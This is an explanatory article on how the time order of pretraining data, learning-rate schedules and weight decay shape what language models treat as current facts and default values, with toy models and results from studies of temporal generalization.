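# How the Order of Training Data in Time Affects What Language Models Believe and Value

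## Training order, document dates, and what it means for a model to believe or value something

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a large collection of writing that spans many years, mostly web pages, along with books, papers and computer code. They normally shuffle the collection before training, so a news story from 2012 can come right after a forum post from 2023. A few research groups have instead presented the text roughly in the order people wrote it.

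Training a model on documents in date order might change what it treats as true now, such as which minister holds office or who coaches a team. It might also change the moral and political attitudes the model voices when nobody asks for a particular period or point of view. Experiments on time-ordered text provide direct evidence about the facts. The evidence about attitudes is mostly indirect, because many of the relevant experiments vary how early or late some material enters training without following calendar order.

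### How training proceeds

Training operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks at the token that actually follows and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The program then nudges the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its output) so that the same text would cost a little less next time:

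θ_new = θ_old − η ∇J(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the average loss on the current batch of text, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because the gradient ∇J points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Earlier batches affect this update only through their effect on θ. Practical optimizers also keep running averages of recent gradients, but they don't store the earlier batches themselves.

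According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), the learning rate usually rises during a warm-up and then decays, and developers commonly save high-quality data for the part of the run where the decay is fast. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) raised the rate to 0.001 over the first 2,000 steps, held it there for most of a run of about 600,000 steps, and lowered it to 0.0001 over the last 30,000.

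Training also comes in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*). Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Midtraining follows, on a smaller and more selective mixture. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model family of the same name used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and another 50 to 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers). For the larger of the two models, the stages before post-training took about 47 days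 and post-training took about nine.

*OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term midtraining has no settled definition and reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. Most usage fits the description in *ReMiT* (2026), in which the data shift from general web text toward code, science and reasoning while the learning rate falls to nearly zero. Liu and colleagues call this a coarse curriculum because it orders whole bodies of text rather than single examples. So developers who shuffle their data still order it by quality and subject, and mix documents of different dates within each stage.

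### When it happened, when someone wrote it, when training reached it

A training document has three times associated with it, which can vary independently: when the event it describes happened, when it was written, and when the model trains on it. If a club's coach was A in 2019 and B in 2024, a journalist might write about A's season in 2019 or in a retrospective five years later, and the model might train on that article at step 500 or step 500,000. Similarly, a 2024 essay on the 1924 election belongs to 2024 when documents are ordered by when they were written, but its position in training depends only on how the developers arranged the data.

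The order of sentences inside a document does not make up for this either. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that sentence order in ordinary text is only weakly related to the order of events.

The document's date is the hardest of the three to determine. Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has used software called a crawler to copy web pages since 2008 and publishes each round as a separate archive, or snapshot. A snapshot's date records when the crawler fetched a page. *DHPLT* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova, 2026), which uses these dates to sort web text in 41 languages into periods, points out that the crawl date is only the latest date the text could have been written. A crawler in 2024 can fetch a page from 2001, or a new page that contains text from 2001.

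This is common, because a crawler copies whatever is online and most pages stay online for years. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took pages that Common Crawl had collected in each year since 2013 and tried to load them in October 2023. About 69% of the pages collected in 2015 still loaded, though the researchers did not check whether the text had changed. Common Crawl's April 2024 snapshot held 2.7 billion pages, of which 0.98 billion came from addresses the crawler had never visited before (*April 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2024). Nearly two thirds of the addresses in a "2024" snapshot were therefore ones it had already visited, and even the new addresses may hold old writing.

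Studies of actual training sets have found text years older than the crawls that collected it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sampled a million addresses from C4, a popular training set taken from a single crawl in April 2019, and looked up when the Internet Archive had first recorded each one. It estimated that 92% of the text dated from 2011 to 2019, and that some was ten to twenty years older than the crawl. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) examined versions of Wikipedia articles and found that crawls from 2023 contained versions going back to 2016, partly because the filters that should remove duplicates miss near-copies. In RedPajama, an open training set that includes a full copy of Wikipedia from 2023, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were older versions. The model trained on it was best at predicting Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. The paper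 calls this best-matching date the effective cutoff, as opposed to the cutoff the developer announces.

Most web pages don't come with a reliable date. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found that servers sent a "Last-Modified" date with only about 17% of pages, and many of those dates are useless. Among 7.4 million dated pages from two days of crawling in September 2023, 53% gave the exact second of the crawler's visit, evidently because the server had built the page on request. News sites are better, but *ReGKG-2025* (2026) still lists 8,062 articles, 2.9% of its records, that an archive had captured before their stated time of publication. Document dating methods, surveyed in *It's High Time* (2025), estimate a date from a text's wording or from outside traces such as the first tweet linking to it. For trillions of tokens, the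 practical choice so far has been the crawl date. Chronological pretraining on web data therefore usually means training on crawl snapshots in sequence, and each snapshot includes a good deal of older text.

### The same club in three orders

Suppose a 2019 snapshot has 1,000 pages naming A as the coach, and a 2024 snapshot has 600 pages naming B and 400 older pages that still name A. None of the pages mentions a year.

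In shuffled pretraining, all 2,000 pages arrive mixed together. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so the lowest-loss prediction for "the club's coach is" is 70% A and 30% B. The model favors A because more pages name A, although that answer is five years out of date. In chronological pretraining, the 2019 pages come first and the 2024 pages last. A model that adapted fully to the last batch of pages would give B a 60% probability. Reversed order starts with the 2024 pages and ends with the 2019 pages, which all name A. Real models will land somewhere between the overall mixture and the final pages, and exactly where has to be measured.

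If the pages state years, the conflict goes away in principle. "A coached in 2019" and "B coached in 2024" are both true, and a model can learn both in any order. But much writing leaves out the year because readers at the time know it.

### What counts as a belief

A model's "belief" here means only the answer it gives the highest probability. Researchers can ask a question with a year ("Who was the coach in 2019?") or without one ("Who is the coach?"). The undated question shows which answer the model treats as current, and the dated one shows whether it can still name the coach from a past year.

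Testers commonly either give the model a list of candidate answers and compare the probabilities it assigns them, or let it write freely and grade the text. The results can differ. Fabre and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with the Charlotte Hornets, a basketball team whose coach was James Borrego in 2019 and Charles Lee in 2024. In their example for 2024, the model ranks Lee first among four names, which earns full marks, but in free text it names Steve Clifford, whom it ranked second, and earns zero. Neither method is more correct than the other, but a study that reports only rankings may credit a model with knowledge its users would rarely see.

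A model's top-ranked answer may also be inconsistent with its other answers. Qiu and colleagues asked models whether one event came before another and then whether it came after. GPT-4, the best model they tested, gave the same yes or no to both questions in 27% of cases. These were 2023 models, and current ones may do far better, but the test is still a good one. *Believe It or Not* (2025) uses a stricter standard for belief: the model should apply the fact in varied contexts and maintain it when challenged, and its internal representation of the fact should resemble those of true statements. By that standard, further training on documents written to convey a false fact worked well, while prompt instructions and direct parameter edits gave shallower results. Most studies of training order measure only the weaker kind of belief, in which the model ranks an answer first.

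### What counts as a value

A default value is the moral or political position a model expresses when the prompt doesn't specify a period, person or viewpoint. In practice, it is the model's multiple-choice or free-text answer to a question such as "May a teacher cane a pupil who talks back?"

The condition about unspecified viewpoints is important because a model's answer can express a view the model doesn't hold. If asked what most schoolmasters thought of caning in 1900, a good model will answer that they approved, but this is a fact about 1900 and doesn't show that the model approves. A model might also condemn caning because it predicts that the questioner expects condemnation. The problem is worse for a model with no post-training, which continues the text in front of it, so a question in the style of a Victorian manual is likely to get a Victorian answer. Its default depends heavily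 on the wording, so a tester needs to try many wordings before calling any answer a default.

The gap between ranked options and free text probably matters more for values than for facts. A model forced to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" can't say "it depends" or decline to answer, though it might do either in free text. The Hornets example concerns a fact and proves nothing about values, but it is reason enough to want both kinds of test. The tests of deep belief may not carry over to values either, because *Believe It or Not* covers isolated facts and leaves beliefs about right and wrong to future work.

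### Override and forgetting

Suppose a model answers a question with A after training on pages from 2019, and with B after further training on pages from 2024. This change in its default answer is an override. If the model still answers A when asked about 2019, it has kept the older fact. If it now answers B for 2019 too, it has forgotten the older fact, or at least the question no longer retrieves it. The same distinction applies to values. A model that stops defending caning may have lost the old disposition or may still express it under a different prompt, and its default answer alone doesn't show which.

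Researchers usually use a coarser measure of forgetting, the rise in loss on held-out text of the earlier kind. Liu and colleagues define it as the loss on pretraining text after later training minus the loss before. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), loss on held-out midtraining text rose when reinforcement learning ran as a separate stage. When the developers kept mixing midtraining text into that stage, at no more than 5% of tokens, the loss fell below its starting value. A rise in average loss shows that the model has become worse at predicting that kind of text overall, but it may not show what happened to any single fact or norm.

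### Which data, and in what order

The mixing experiment changed more than the order, because the mixed runs also continued to include midtraining text that the separate stage did not. Studies often vary both which documents a model is trained on and the order of those documents. A historical model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, differs from an ordinary one in content, whatever the order of its training data. Fabre and colleagues set out to compare orders, but their ordered run covers snapshots from 2018 to 2025 and their shuffled run covers only 2020 to 2024, a mismatch they acknowledge.

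Experiments on timing can also change other variables at the same time. Liu and colleagues compared two training runs of 128 billion tokens. One used a mixture with 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onward, and the other switched to pure code at 83 billion. The early mixture did better, both on code and in retaining general text. But the runs also differed in the concentration and amount of code. The early mixture had roughly 23 billion tokens of code, and the late switch had 45 billion. A larger amount of code therefore cannot explain the early mixture's advantage, but the earlier start and the general text kept in the mix both could.

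A clean test of order would give two models the same documents, the same number of steps and the same learning-rate schedule, and change only the sequence. But changing the sequence also changes which data come last. A chronological run ends on the newest snapshot, a reversed run on the oldest, and a shuffled run on a mix of all of them. The last data have a special position because the learning rate is falling and no later training can shift the parameters again. Fabre and colleagues took their ordered model after the 2021 snapshots and ran its final 30,000 steps, about 126 billion tokens, on text from 2024 instead of 2021. Its score on a broad set of language and knowledge tests rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. They attribute this to better text in the 2024 crawl, which is plausible. A gap between an ordered and a shuffled model could therefore come from the final stretch of training rather than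 from the order of the data before it.

One useful control is a run in reverse order, which shows whether the newest text has more influence because it is new or because it comes last. If the reversed model favours coach A as firmly as the chronological model favours B, the cause is position. A second control gives every model the same final phase of training, which shows whether the earlier order still has an effect. Finished assistants already have something close to this, because their training ends with post-training rather than the newest web crawl. Post-training may matter more than the order of the snapshots, especially for the assistants' values.

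## Why the order of examples changes the trained model

Two models trained on the same documents in different orders can end up different, because each update starts from the parameters the previous update produced. We can use calculus to find the size of the difference in the simplest case, where training takes one step on text A and one on text B.

### Two steps in two orders

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss on A and on B at the starting parameters θ_0. Let H_A and H_B be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. A step on A gives

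θ_1 = θ_0 − η g_A

The program then computes B's gradient at θ_1, where it differs slightly from g_B. The parameters have moved by −η g_A, so B's gradient is now about g_B − η H_B g_A. Taking the second step with that gradient gives

θ_AB ≈ θ_0 − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

Starting with B instead swaps the letters in the last term and leaves the rest alone. Subtracting one result from the other cancels everything except

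θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)

where O(η³) stands for leftovers that shrink with the cube of the learning rate. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this for plain gradient descent on smooth losses, and Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, had already applied the same quantity to a model learning two languages.

A training step on A changes B's gradient, and a step on B changes A's gradient. Order matters to the extent that these two changes differ. If neither step affects the other's gradient, order makes no difference at this level of approximation.

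The effect of one swap is tiny, since a learning rate of 0.001 makes η² one millionth. Turning a shuffled corpus into a chronological one, however, swaps an enormous number of pairs. The formula explains why order matters, but it predicts the total effect of so many swaps poorly, so studying long runs requires other tools. Sweeney used the formula to predict which of two orders would give the lower loss on a third body of text. In instruction tuning, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time after one step on each source and 73.1% after 20 steps on each, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these tests trained only 1–2% of the model's parameters.

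### One parameter and two norms

A toy model with a single parameter w shows how small effects add up. Let w = 0 stand for an old norm and w = 1 for a new one. Each training example has a value y of 0 or 1, and training moves w a small fraction α of the way toward it:

w ← w + α(y − w)

This is gradient descent on the loss ½(y − w)², with α as the learning rate. Both second derivatives equal 1 and the two gradients differ by 1, so swapping the order of one old example and one new one changes w by exactly α², or 0.0001 when α = 0.01.

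A model starts at w = 0 and trains on 900 old examples and 100 new ones. In date order, the old examples leave w at 0, and n new examples then raise it to 1 − (1 − α)^n. That is 0.63 after 100 new examples, and it would be 0.95 after 300. Starting with nine million old examples instead of 900 would give the same result, because w would still be 0 when the new examples began. In reverse order, w climbs to 0.63 and the 900 old examples then pull it back to less than 0.0001. In shuffled order, w settles near 0.1, the share of new examples in the data, and fluctuates around that by about 0.02. The same thousand examples therefore leave the model holding the new norm in date order, almost nothing but the old norm in reverse order, and mostly the old norm in shuffled order.

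The analogy fails because w can hold only one value, while a large language model can store both norms along with their contexts. It can therefore fit both the old and the new examples, continuing a Victorian school manual one way and a modern teachers' handbook another.

But chronological pretraining might make this kind of storage less likely. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) points out that chronological and shuffled training have the same overall objective, but that the year is a much less useful cue within a chronological stretch of data. If every document in the current stretch comes from 2024, the model can predict the text well without using the year. It may then change its general answer, whereas a shuffled run would have taught it two answers, each tied to a date. The paper's argument is about facts stored in records, and applying it to norms is a guess.

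### How long an update lasts

The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, a procedure known as weight decay:

θ_t = (1 − ηλ) θ_(t−1) − η u_t

Here u_t is the current update direction, built from running averages of recent gradients, and λ sets the strength of the decay. The decay makes the parameters a weighted average of all past updates, as *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) explains, building on work by Wang and Aitchison. At a constant learning rate, an update made n steps ago keeps a fraction (1 − ηλ)^n of its original size. After 1/(ηλ) steps that fraction is about 37%.

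Fabre and colleagues held η at 0.001 for most of their chronological run. If λ was 0.1, the usual value for language models, then 1/(ηλ) is 10,000 steps, or 42 billion tokens at 4.2 million tokens a step. As in the toy model, with ηλ in place of α, the last 10,000 steps supply 63% of the total weight and the last 30,000 supply 95%. Taken literally, this means that a model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens would depend almost entirely on the last 126 billion.

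A model can retain a fact even after the update that taught it has shrunk. Later updates start from parameters that earlier ones shaped, which Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge their account leaves out. If a piece of knowledge fades a little, the model predicts the next text that relies on it a little worse, and the resulting gradient restores it. Nearly every document renews English grammar in this way. Shrinking also needn't change which answer the model ranks first. If a model scores one coach at 6 and another at 4, and both scores fall by half, the first coach still ranks higher.

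There is also direct evidence of long retention. Pythia's developers prompted a 12-billion-parameter version of this open model with the first 32 tokens of each of its training sequences and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorized sequences were spread about evenly across the training run. This evidence is not decisive, because many memorized passages probably occur more than once in the data, and the model may reproduce an early passage because it saw a later copy. A more artificial test, using strings of random tokens and a 110-million-parameter model, found measurable forgetting.

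An update therefore lasts roughly 42 billion tokens if nothing renews it. Newer writing that rejects an old norm can still renew the model's knowledge of it, as when a history of schooling explains at length why teachers used the cane. If nobody writes about an old norm any more, only the original updates sustain the model's knowledge of it.

### What a falling learning rate does to the last examples

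No training follows the last documents to undo what they taught, but the falling learning rate means that each one changes the model less. In the toy model, if α falls in a straight line from 0.01 to zero over the 100 new examples, w reaches only 0.39 instead of 0.63. If α has already dropped to 0.001 when the new examples begin, w reaches 0.10, no higher than in a shuffled run.

For AdamW the weight on the update from step i is

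c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_(i+1) λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

where T is the last step. The first factor falls when the learning rate falls, and the remaining factors grow toward 1 as the end approaches. In the run by Fabre and colleagues, if the rate fell in a straight line over the final 30,000 steps and λ was again 0.1, the updates with the most weight come from about halfway through that phase, and they count more than three times as much as the very last ones.

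Developers accept this handicap because a falling learning rate improves the model overall. Each batch is a small sample of the data, so its gradient contains random error, and smaller steps at the end average more of that error away. In *Straight to Zero*, a 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss when trained on 80 tokens per parameter with the rate falling to zero than when trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the rate falling to a tenth of its peak. Those runs used shuffled data, though, where the last batch is no more valuable than any other.

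Lowering the learning rate during training can cancel the benefit of a deliberate data order. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from the lowest-quality text to the highest. At a constant learning rate, the models trained on sorted data did clearly better. Their advantage shrank under the usual decaying schedules, and shrank further when the decay was longer or ended at a lower rate. The researchers then lowered the rate only to about a third of its peak and averaged the parameters from several late points in the run, which removes some of the noise that further decay would have removed. With sorted data, this combination beat ordinary shuffled training by an average of 1.64% across standard benchmarks.

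The best order can reverse when only the learning rate changes. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that mixing general web text into a late phase can improve performance on the specialized data that the phase is meant to teach. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested when this holds, using a 630-million-parameter model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The model then trained on another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematics. Introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout this extra training, but saving all the mathematics for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only over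 the last 10–40% of the period in which the model saw it. A larger model of a different design showed the same reversal.

Production recipes show the same interaction. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs, two of which raised the share of curated data over the final 10% of training. The extra curated data helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly hurt under a cosine schedule, where the rate had already fallen to a low level. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers used a version of Luo and colleagues' remedy. They kept the rate constant late in training and averaged six saved versions of the model.

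These experiments sorted text by quality or subject, not by date. But they mean that a comparison between chronological and shuffled pretraining holds only for the learning-rate schedule it used. A comparison that uses a schedule tuned for shuffled data will tend to understate how much the newest text can influence the model.

### Measuring which part of a run the model retains

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) introduced a way to measure the effect of training position directly. They trained a model on shuffled data, then went back and computed the finished model's loss on every batch it had seen:

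L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

The training re-evaluation curve plots the loss of the final model, with parameters θ_T, on each training batch B_t against the step t at which the model trained on it. The curve has a valley, where the final model fits the batches better than the rest. Shuffled batches are alike on average, so the curve would be flat if position made no difference. The model does about as well on early batches as on text it has never seen. It has lost any advantage specific to those documents, although it may well have kept what it learned from them about language in general.

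The valley often lies before the end of the run. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a hundredth after 70% of the steps, the valley came before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling afterwards. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the curve turned upward just before the end.

They then tested whether the valley is the best place for valuable data. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models of 610 million parameters, each on 50 billion tokens, and put the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of each run. Under all three schedules, the model that did best on held-out text of the same kind was the one that had the code-heavy text in the tenth where the curve was lowest.

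Researchers don't need to finish a run to know its curve, because the AdamW weights predict the shape fairly well:

predicted curve = 1 − √c(t) × t^m

Here t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, c(t) is the rescaled weight from the previous formula, and m is a fitted number. The factor t^m reduces the weight of early updates, which lose effect as the rest of the network changes. Values of m fitted on 111-million-parameter models gave predicted curves that correlated at about 0.98 with the measured curves for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

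The prediction also explains a puzzling result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Adding the training problems from a school mathematics benchmark at the end of training helped the 8-billion-parameter model on that benchmark but did not help the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger model saw this data for about three steps, at a learning rate below one millionth and falling to zero, so it could have learned almost nothing from it.

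The largest test resembles a developer's update to a finished model. Bergsma and colleagues took a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on 18 billion more, including a block of 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics. The block helped more when it came halfway through the extra training than at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. At the highest rate, though, even the better placement left the model worse at mathematics than before the extra training. The differences were small, as expected for a block that made up 0.14% of all the training data. The result suggests that developers who keep updating a model with new crawls should place the newest text somewhat before the end of each update. The experiment didn't include text that contradicted what the model already knew, so it doesn't show how well a model would retain a late correction.

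### When early data gets in the way

Early training can also make later material harder to learn. Harwani and Zheng (2026) call this effect primacy bias in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*.

Harwani and Zheng first showed this in small image classifiers. Some networks began by learning random labels for the images, and others began with the correct labels. Both groups then went through the same long second phase, in which three quarters of the updates used correct labels. Narrow networks that had started with random labels remained less accurate than those that had started with correct ones, while wide networks recovered almost completely. The narrow networks no longer reproduced the early random labels, so remembering those labels did not cause the damage. They also reused more of the same internal units for both tasks than the wide networks did, and Harwani and Zheng suspect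 that such units are hard to repurpose.

The language experiments used models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, each model saw either English or an alternative, which was computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three quarters of the updates were English and one quarter came from the alternative, regardless of which the model had seen first. At all three sizes, the models that started with the alternative finished with a higher loss on English.

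This is weaker evidence for an order effect than it appears, because the models that started with English also trained on far more of it. English made up 87.5% of their training, against 37.5% for the others. Harwani and Zheng say that each phase was largely long enough for the models to converge, which would make the extra English matter less. But the billion-parameter model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, which is very little by current standards, and a model at that stage would normally still benefit from more data. Harwani and Zheng's proposed fix, Exposure Therapy, has the same problem. It replaces 30% of the updates throughout training with examples from the later material. This improved the model's English and its overall performance, but also brought English into the first half of training.

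The learning rate was constant after warm-up and there was no weight decay, so neither of the mechanisms described above could have weakened the influence of the early or late data. The impairment is probably milder in chronological pretraining, because English from 2024 has far more in common with English from 2014 than with Finnish, and most of what a model learns from the older text remains useful for the newer text.

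Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, avoided the problem of unequal amounts by giving models the same samples in different orders. They trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by linguistic measures such as word frequency and the variety of verbs. Sorting made training more stable in the smallest models, and reversing one of the orders removed much of its gain in accuracy. The differences in stability had narrowed by 410 million parameters. Sorting also changed which sources came early, so the cause might be subject matter rather than linguistic difficulty. Either way, the result suggests that order matters less as models grow, at least for text that doesn't contradict itself.

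### Compatible and contradictory data

That last condition may matter most. If some training text has A followed by B and other text has C followed by D, a model can learn both pairings perfectly, so learning one has no obvious reason to erase the other. But if some text has A followed by B and other text has A followed by C, getting better at predicting one makes the model worse at predicting the other. The model may end up favoring whichever came last, or whichever arrived when the learning rate was high. By this argument, order should matter a good deal when the data is contradictory and little when it is compatible. A cue such as a stated year removes the contradiction, as it did for the two coaches. Similarly, a chatbot's helpfulness might be tied to the chat format and not simply result from post-training having come last.

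In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a direct test. The full project included 761 fine-tuning runs on competition mathematics, using 12 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. To test contradiction, they randomly split one pool of problems in half and wrote the answers as numerals in one half and as words in the other. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the two halves, either one after the other or shuffled together, and measured what share of its correct answers used a given format.

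| Training data | Change in that share, shuffled minus one after the other |
|---|---|
| Numerals in one half, words in the other | −0.268 |
| Correct answers in one half, answers increased by 1 in the other | −0.443 |
| Numerals in both halves (control) | −0.005 |
| Numerals and words, with the convention stated in the input | −0.001 |

Training on one half of the data at a time made the model favor one convention much more strongly but hardly changed its ability to solve the problems. Stating the convention in the input removed the effect. These results match the predictions of both the argument and the toy model, where shuffled data lead to a compromise and the last block of sorted data determines the result.

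The evidence supports the claim about compatible data less well. When Chen and colleagues trained models on pairs of different mathematical skills, shuffling beat training on one skill at a time by 0.048 in summed accuracy, and 76% of that gap came from forgetting the skill trained first. The skills didn't contradict each other, so order can hurt performance even when the data is compatible. Which skill went first seemed to matter much less. The largest difference between two such orders was 0.062, but two repeats of the experiment gave differences of 0.010 and −0.015.

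Results from fine-tuning on a few hundred problems with different answer formats may not carry over to moral norms learned in pretraining. But text from different decades seems to combine both cases. "Caning is acceptable" and "caning is unacceptable" contradict each other, and most web pages have no reliable date to show that the claims come from different periods. However, vocabulary, names and technology often reveal the period, and a model that learns to use those clues can keep both norms. Training order should then make little difference when a question names a year or imitates the style of a period. It should matter most when the question gives no hint of period, which is the kind of question that tests a default value.

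## Why models do worse on text written after their training data

People use language models on text written after the training data ends, whatever order the developers put that data in. Temporal generalization is how well a model performs on such text, or on questions about the later period. A lag inside the training window is a separate problem, where a model gives an old answer although its data included newer text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), versions of the open model OLMo 2 had a cutoff around 2023 but answered some of 18 questions about recurring facts with values from earlier years. Such a model has an effective cutoff earlier than its newest data, and a different mixture or order might fix it. Facts from after the data ends are a harder problem because the training data doesn't contain them.

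The two are easy to confuse when only the company that built a model knows its training cutoff. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls both temporal generalization and treats each model's release date as its cutoff. But the release date is only the latest possible cutoff, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out, so some of the text counted as past may have been written after the model's real cutoff.

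### Two models and one test set

Articles from one month can be harder to predict than articles from another because they are longer, so rising error over time is weak evidence on its own that a model is out of date. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) controlled for this by comparing two models. The "time-stratified" model trained on documents up to September 2017. The control model trained on the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 unseen documents from those two years.

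The researchers compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Test text | Control | Time-stratified | Increase | Share of control's data from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
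| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The increase was largest when the control model was trained on the most text from the test period. The percentages therefore depend on the control model as well as on how much the world changed, and there's no single rate at which models go out of date.

The time-stratified model fell further behind the control as the test months got further from 2017. To study longer gaps, the researchers trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, shifting the training period six months earlier each time, until it ended in September 2012. Perplexity on the 2018–2019 test kept rising as the gap grew. They found the same pattern in earlier test years and in German.

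Common nouns accounted for most of the overall decline because they are so frequent, but predictions of proper nouns and numbers got worse fastest. The model did badly on political names such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo, and its predictions got worse sooner on text about politics and sport than on text about lifestyle.

Making the model larger didn't help much. With 448 million parameters instead of 287 million, the time-stratified model had 5.5% lower perplexity but went out of date just as fast, and by late 2019 the smaller control had lower perplexity than it did. This was only a 60% increase in size, and both models are tiny by current standards, but Zhu and colleagues later found that the performance of larger models, if anything, dropped more on new Wikipedia text.

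Outdated training data matters less when the prompt contains the answer. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models 438 questions about who held government posts in 2019, and models whose training data ended earlier were substantially less accurate. But when they gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them, a model trained on data through 2008 scored the same as one trained on data through 2009.

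They also let the time-stratified model learn during the test. They went through the documents in date order and, after the model had predicted each one, trained it on that document for a few gradient steps. Perplexity fell from 22.45 to 22.17 on the WMT news, and from 23.07 to 20.98 on the abstracts, which was better than the control. Updating only 198,000 of the model's parameters worked nearly as well. On both news collections, the model's predictions still got worse over time, though more slowly on WMT, and its predictions of older text also got worse.

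### Tweets and web pages

In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a model on tweets and updated it every three months with 4.2 million more. The version updated to early 2020 had an error score 13.68% higher on tweets from late 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter. This comparison had no control, so the late 2021 tweets may just have been harder to predict.

The researchers ran one partial control for the amount of training data. Adding tweets from the last quarter of 2021 improved the score on that quarter from 4.565 to 4.463. Adding the same number of tweets from the previous quarter improved it only to 4.534. So roughly 30% of the gain came from more data, and the rest from newer data.

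The most direct recent evidence on web text comes from Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They took three large collections built from Common Crawl and trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection. They then measured the excess loss

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. Subtracting L(t, t) removes the effect of some years being harder than others, as the control did in *Mind the Gap*. Excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the two years, and it was greater when a model trained on an earlier year met later text than the other way round.

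The asymmetry makes sense because people in 2024 write about 2018, and a 2024 snapshot includes pages from 2018 that are still online, but nothing from 2018 describes the events of 2024.

Some of the drop in performance may come from how Common Crawl collects pages. The topics in all three collections shifted most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl expanded its coverage and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A model trained on text from 2016 would have done worse on the 2017 text even if the web itself had not changed.

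### Putting the year in front of the text

A model might do better on text from later years if it learned which facts tend to change. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tried to teach this by putting a short string such as "year: 2014" in front of each training text. They took T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, and trained it further on news articles from 2010 to 2018, a million from each year, with names and dates blanked out. They trained one version on articles with the year in front and another on the same articles without it, both in shuffled order. A third approach used nine separate models, one for each year.

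The researchers tested the models on statements whose answers change over time, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___." For 2019 and 2020, the dated model scored 22.2 out of 100, the undated model 19.8, and the 2018 model 21.8. The dated model's perplexity was 20% higher on news from those two years than on news from 2010–2018, and the undated model's was 23% higher. The yearly models' perplexity was 71% higher, probably because each had trained on so little text.

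When an answer changed after the training period, none of the models predicted the new one. The dated model did better only because it got more of the unchanged answers right. For example, when asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the undated model named Janet Yellen, who had left in early 2018, while the dated model correctly named her successor, Jerome Powell. As with the two coaches, the undated model tends to give the name that appears more often, whereas the dated model can give the most recent one.

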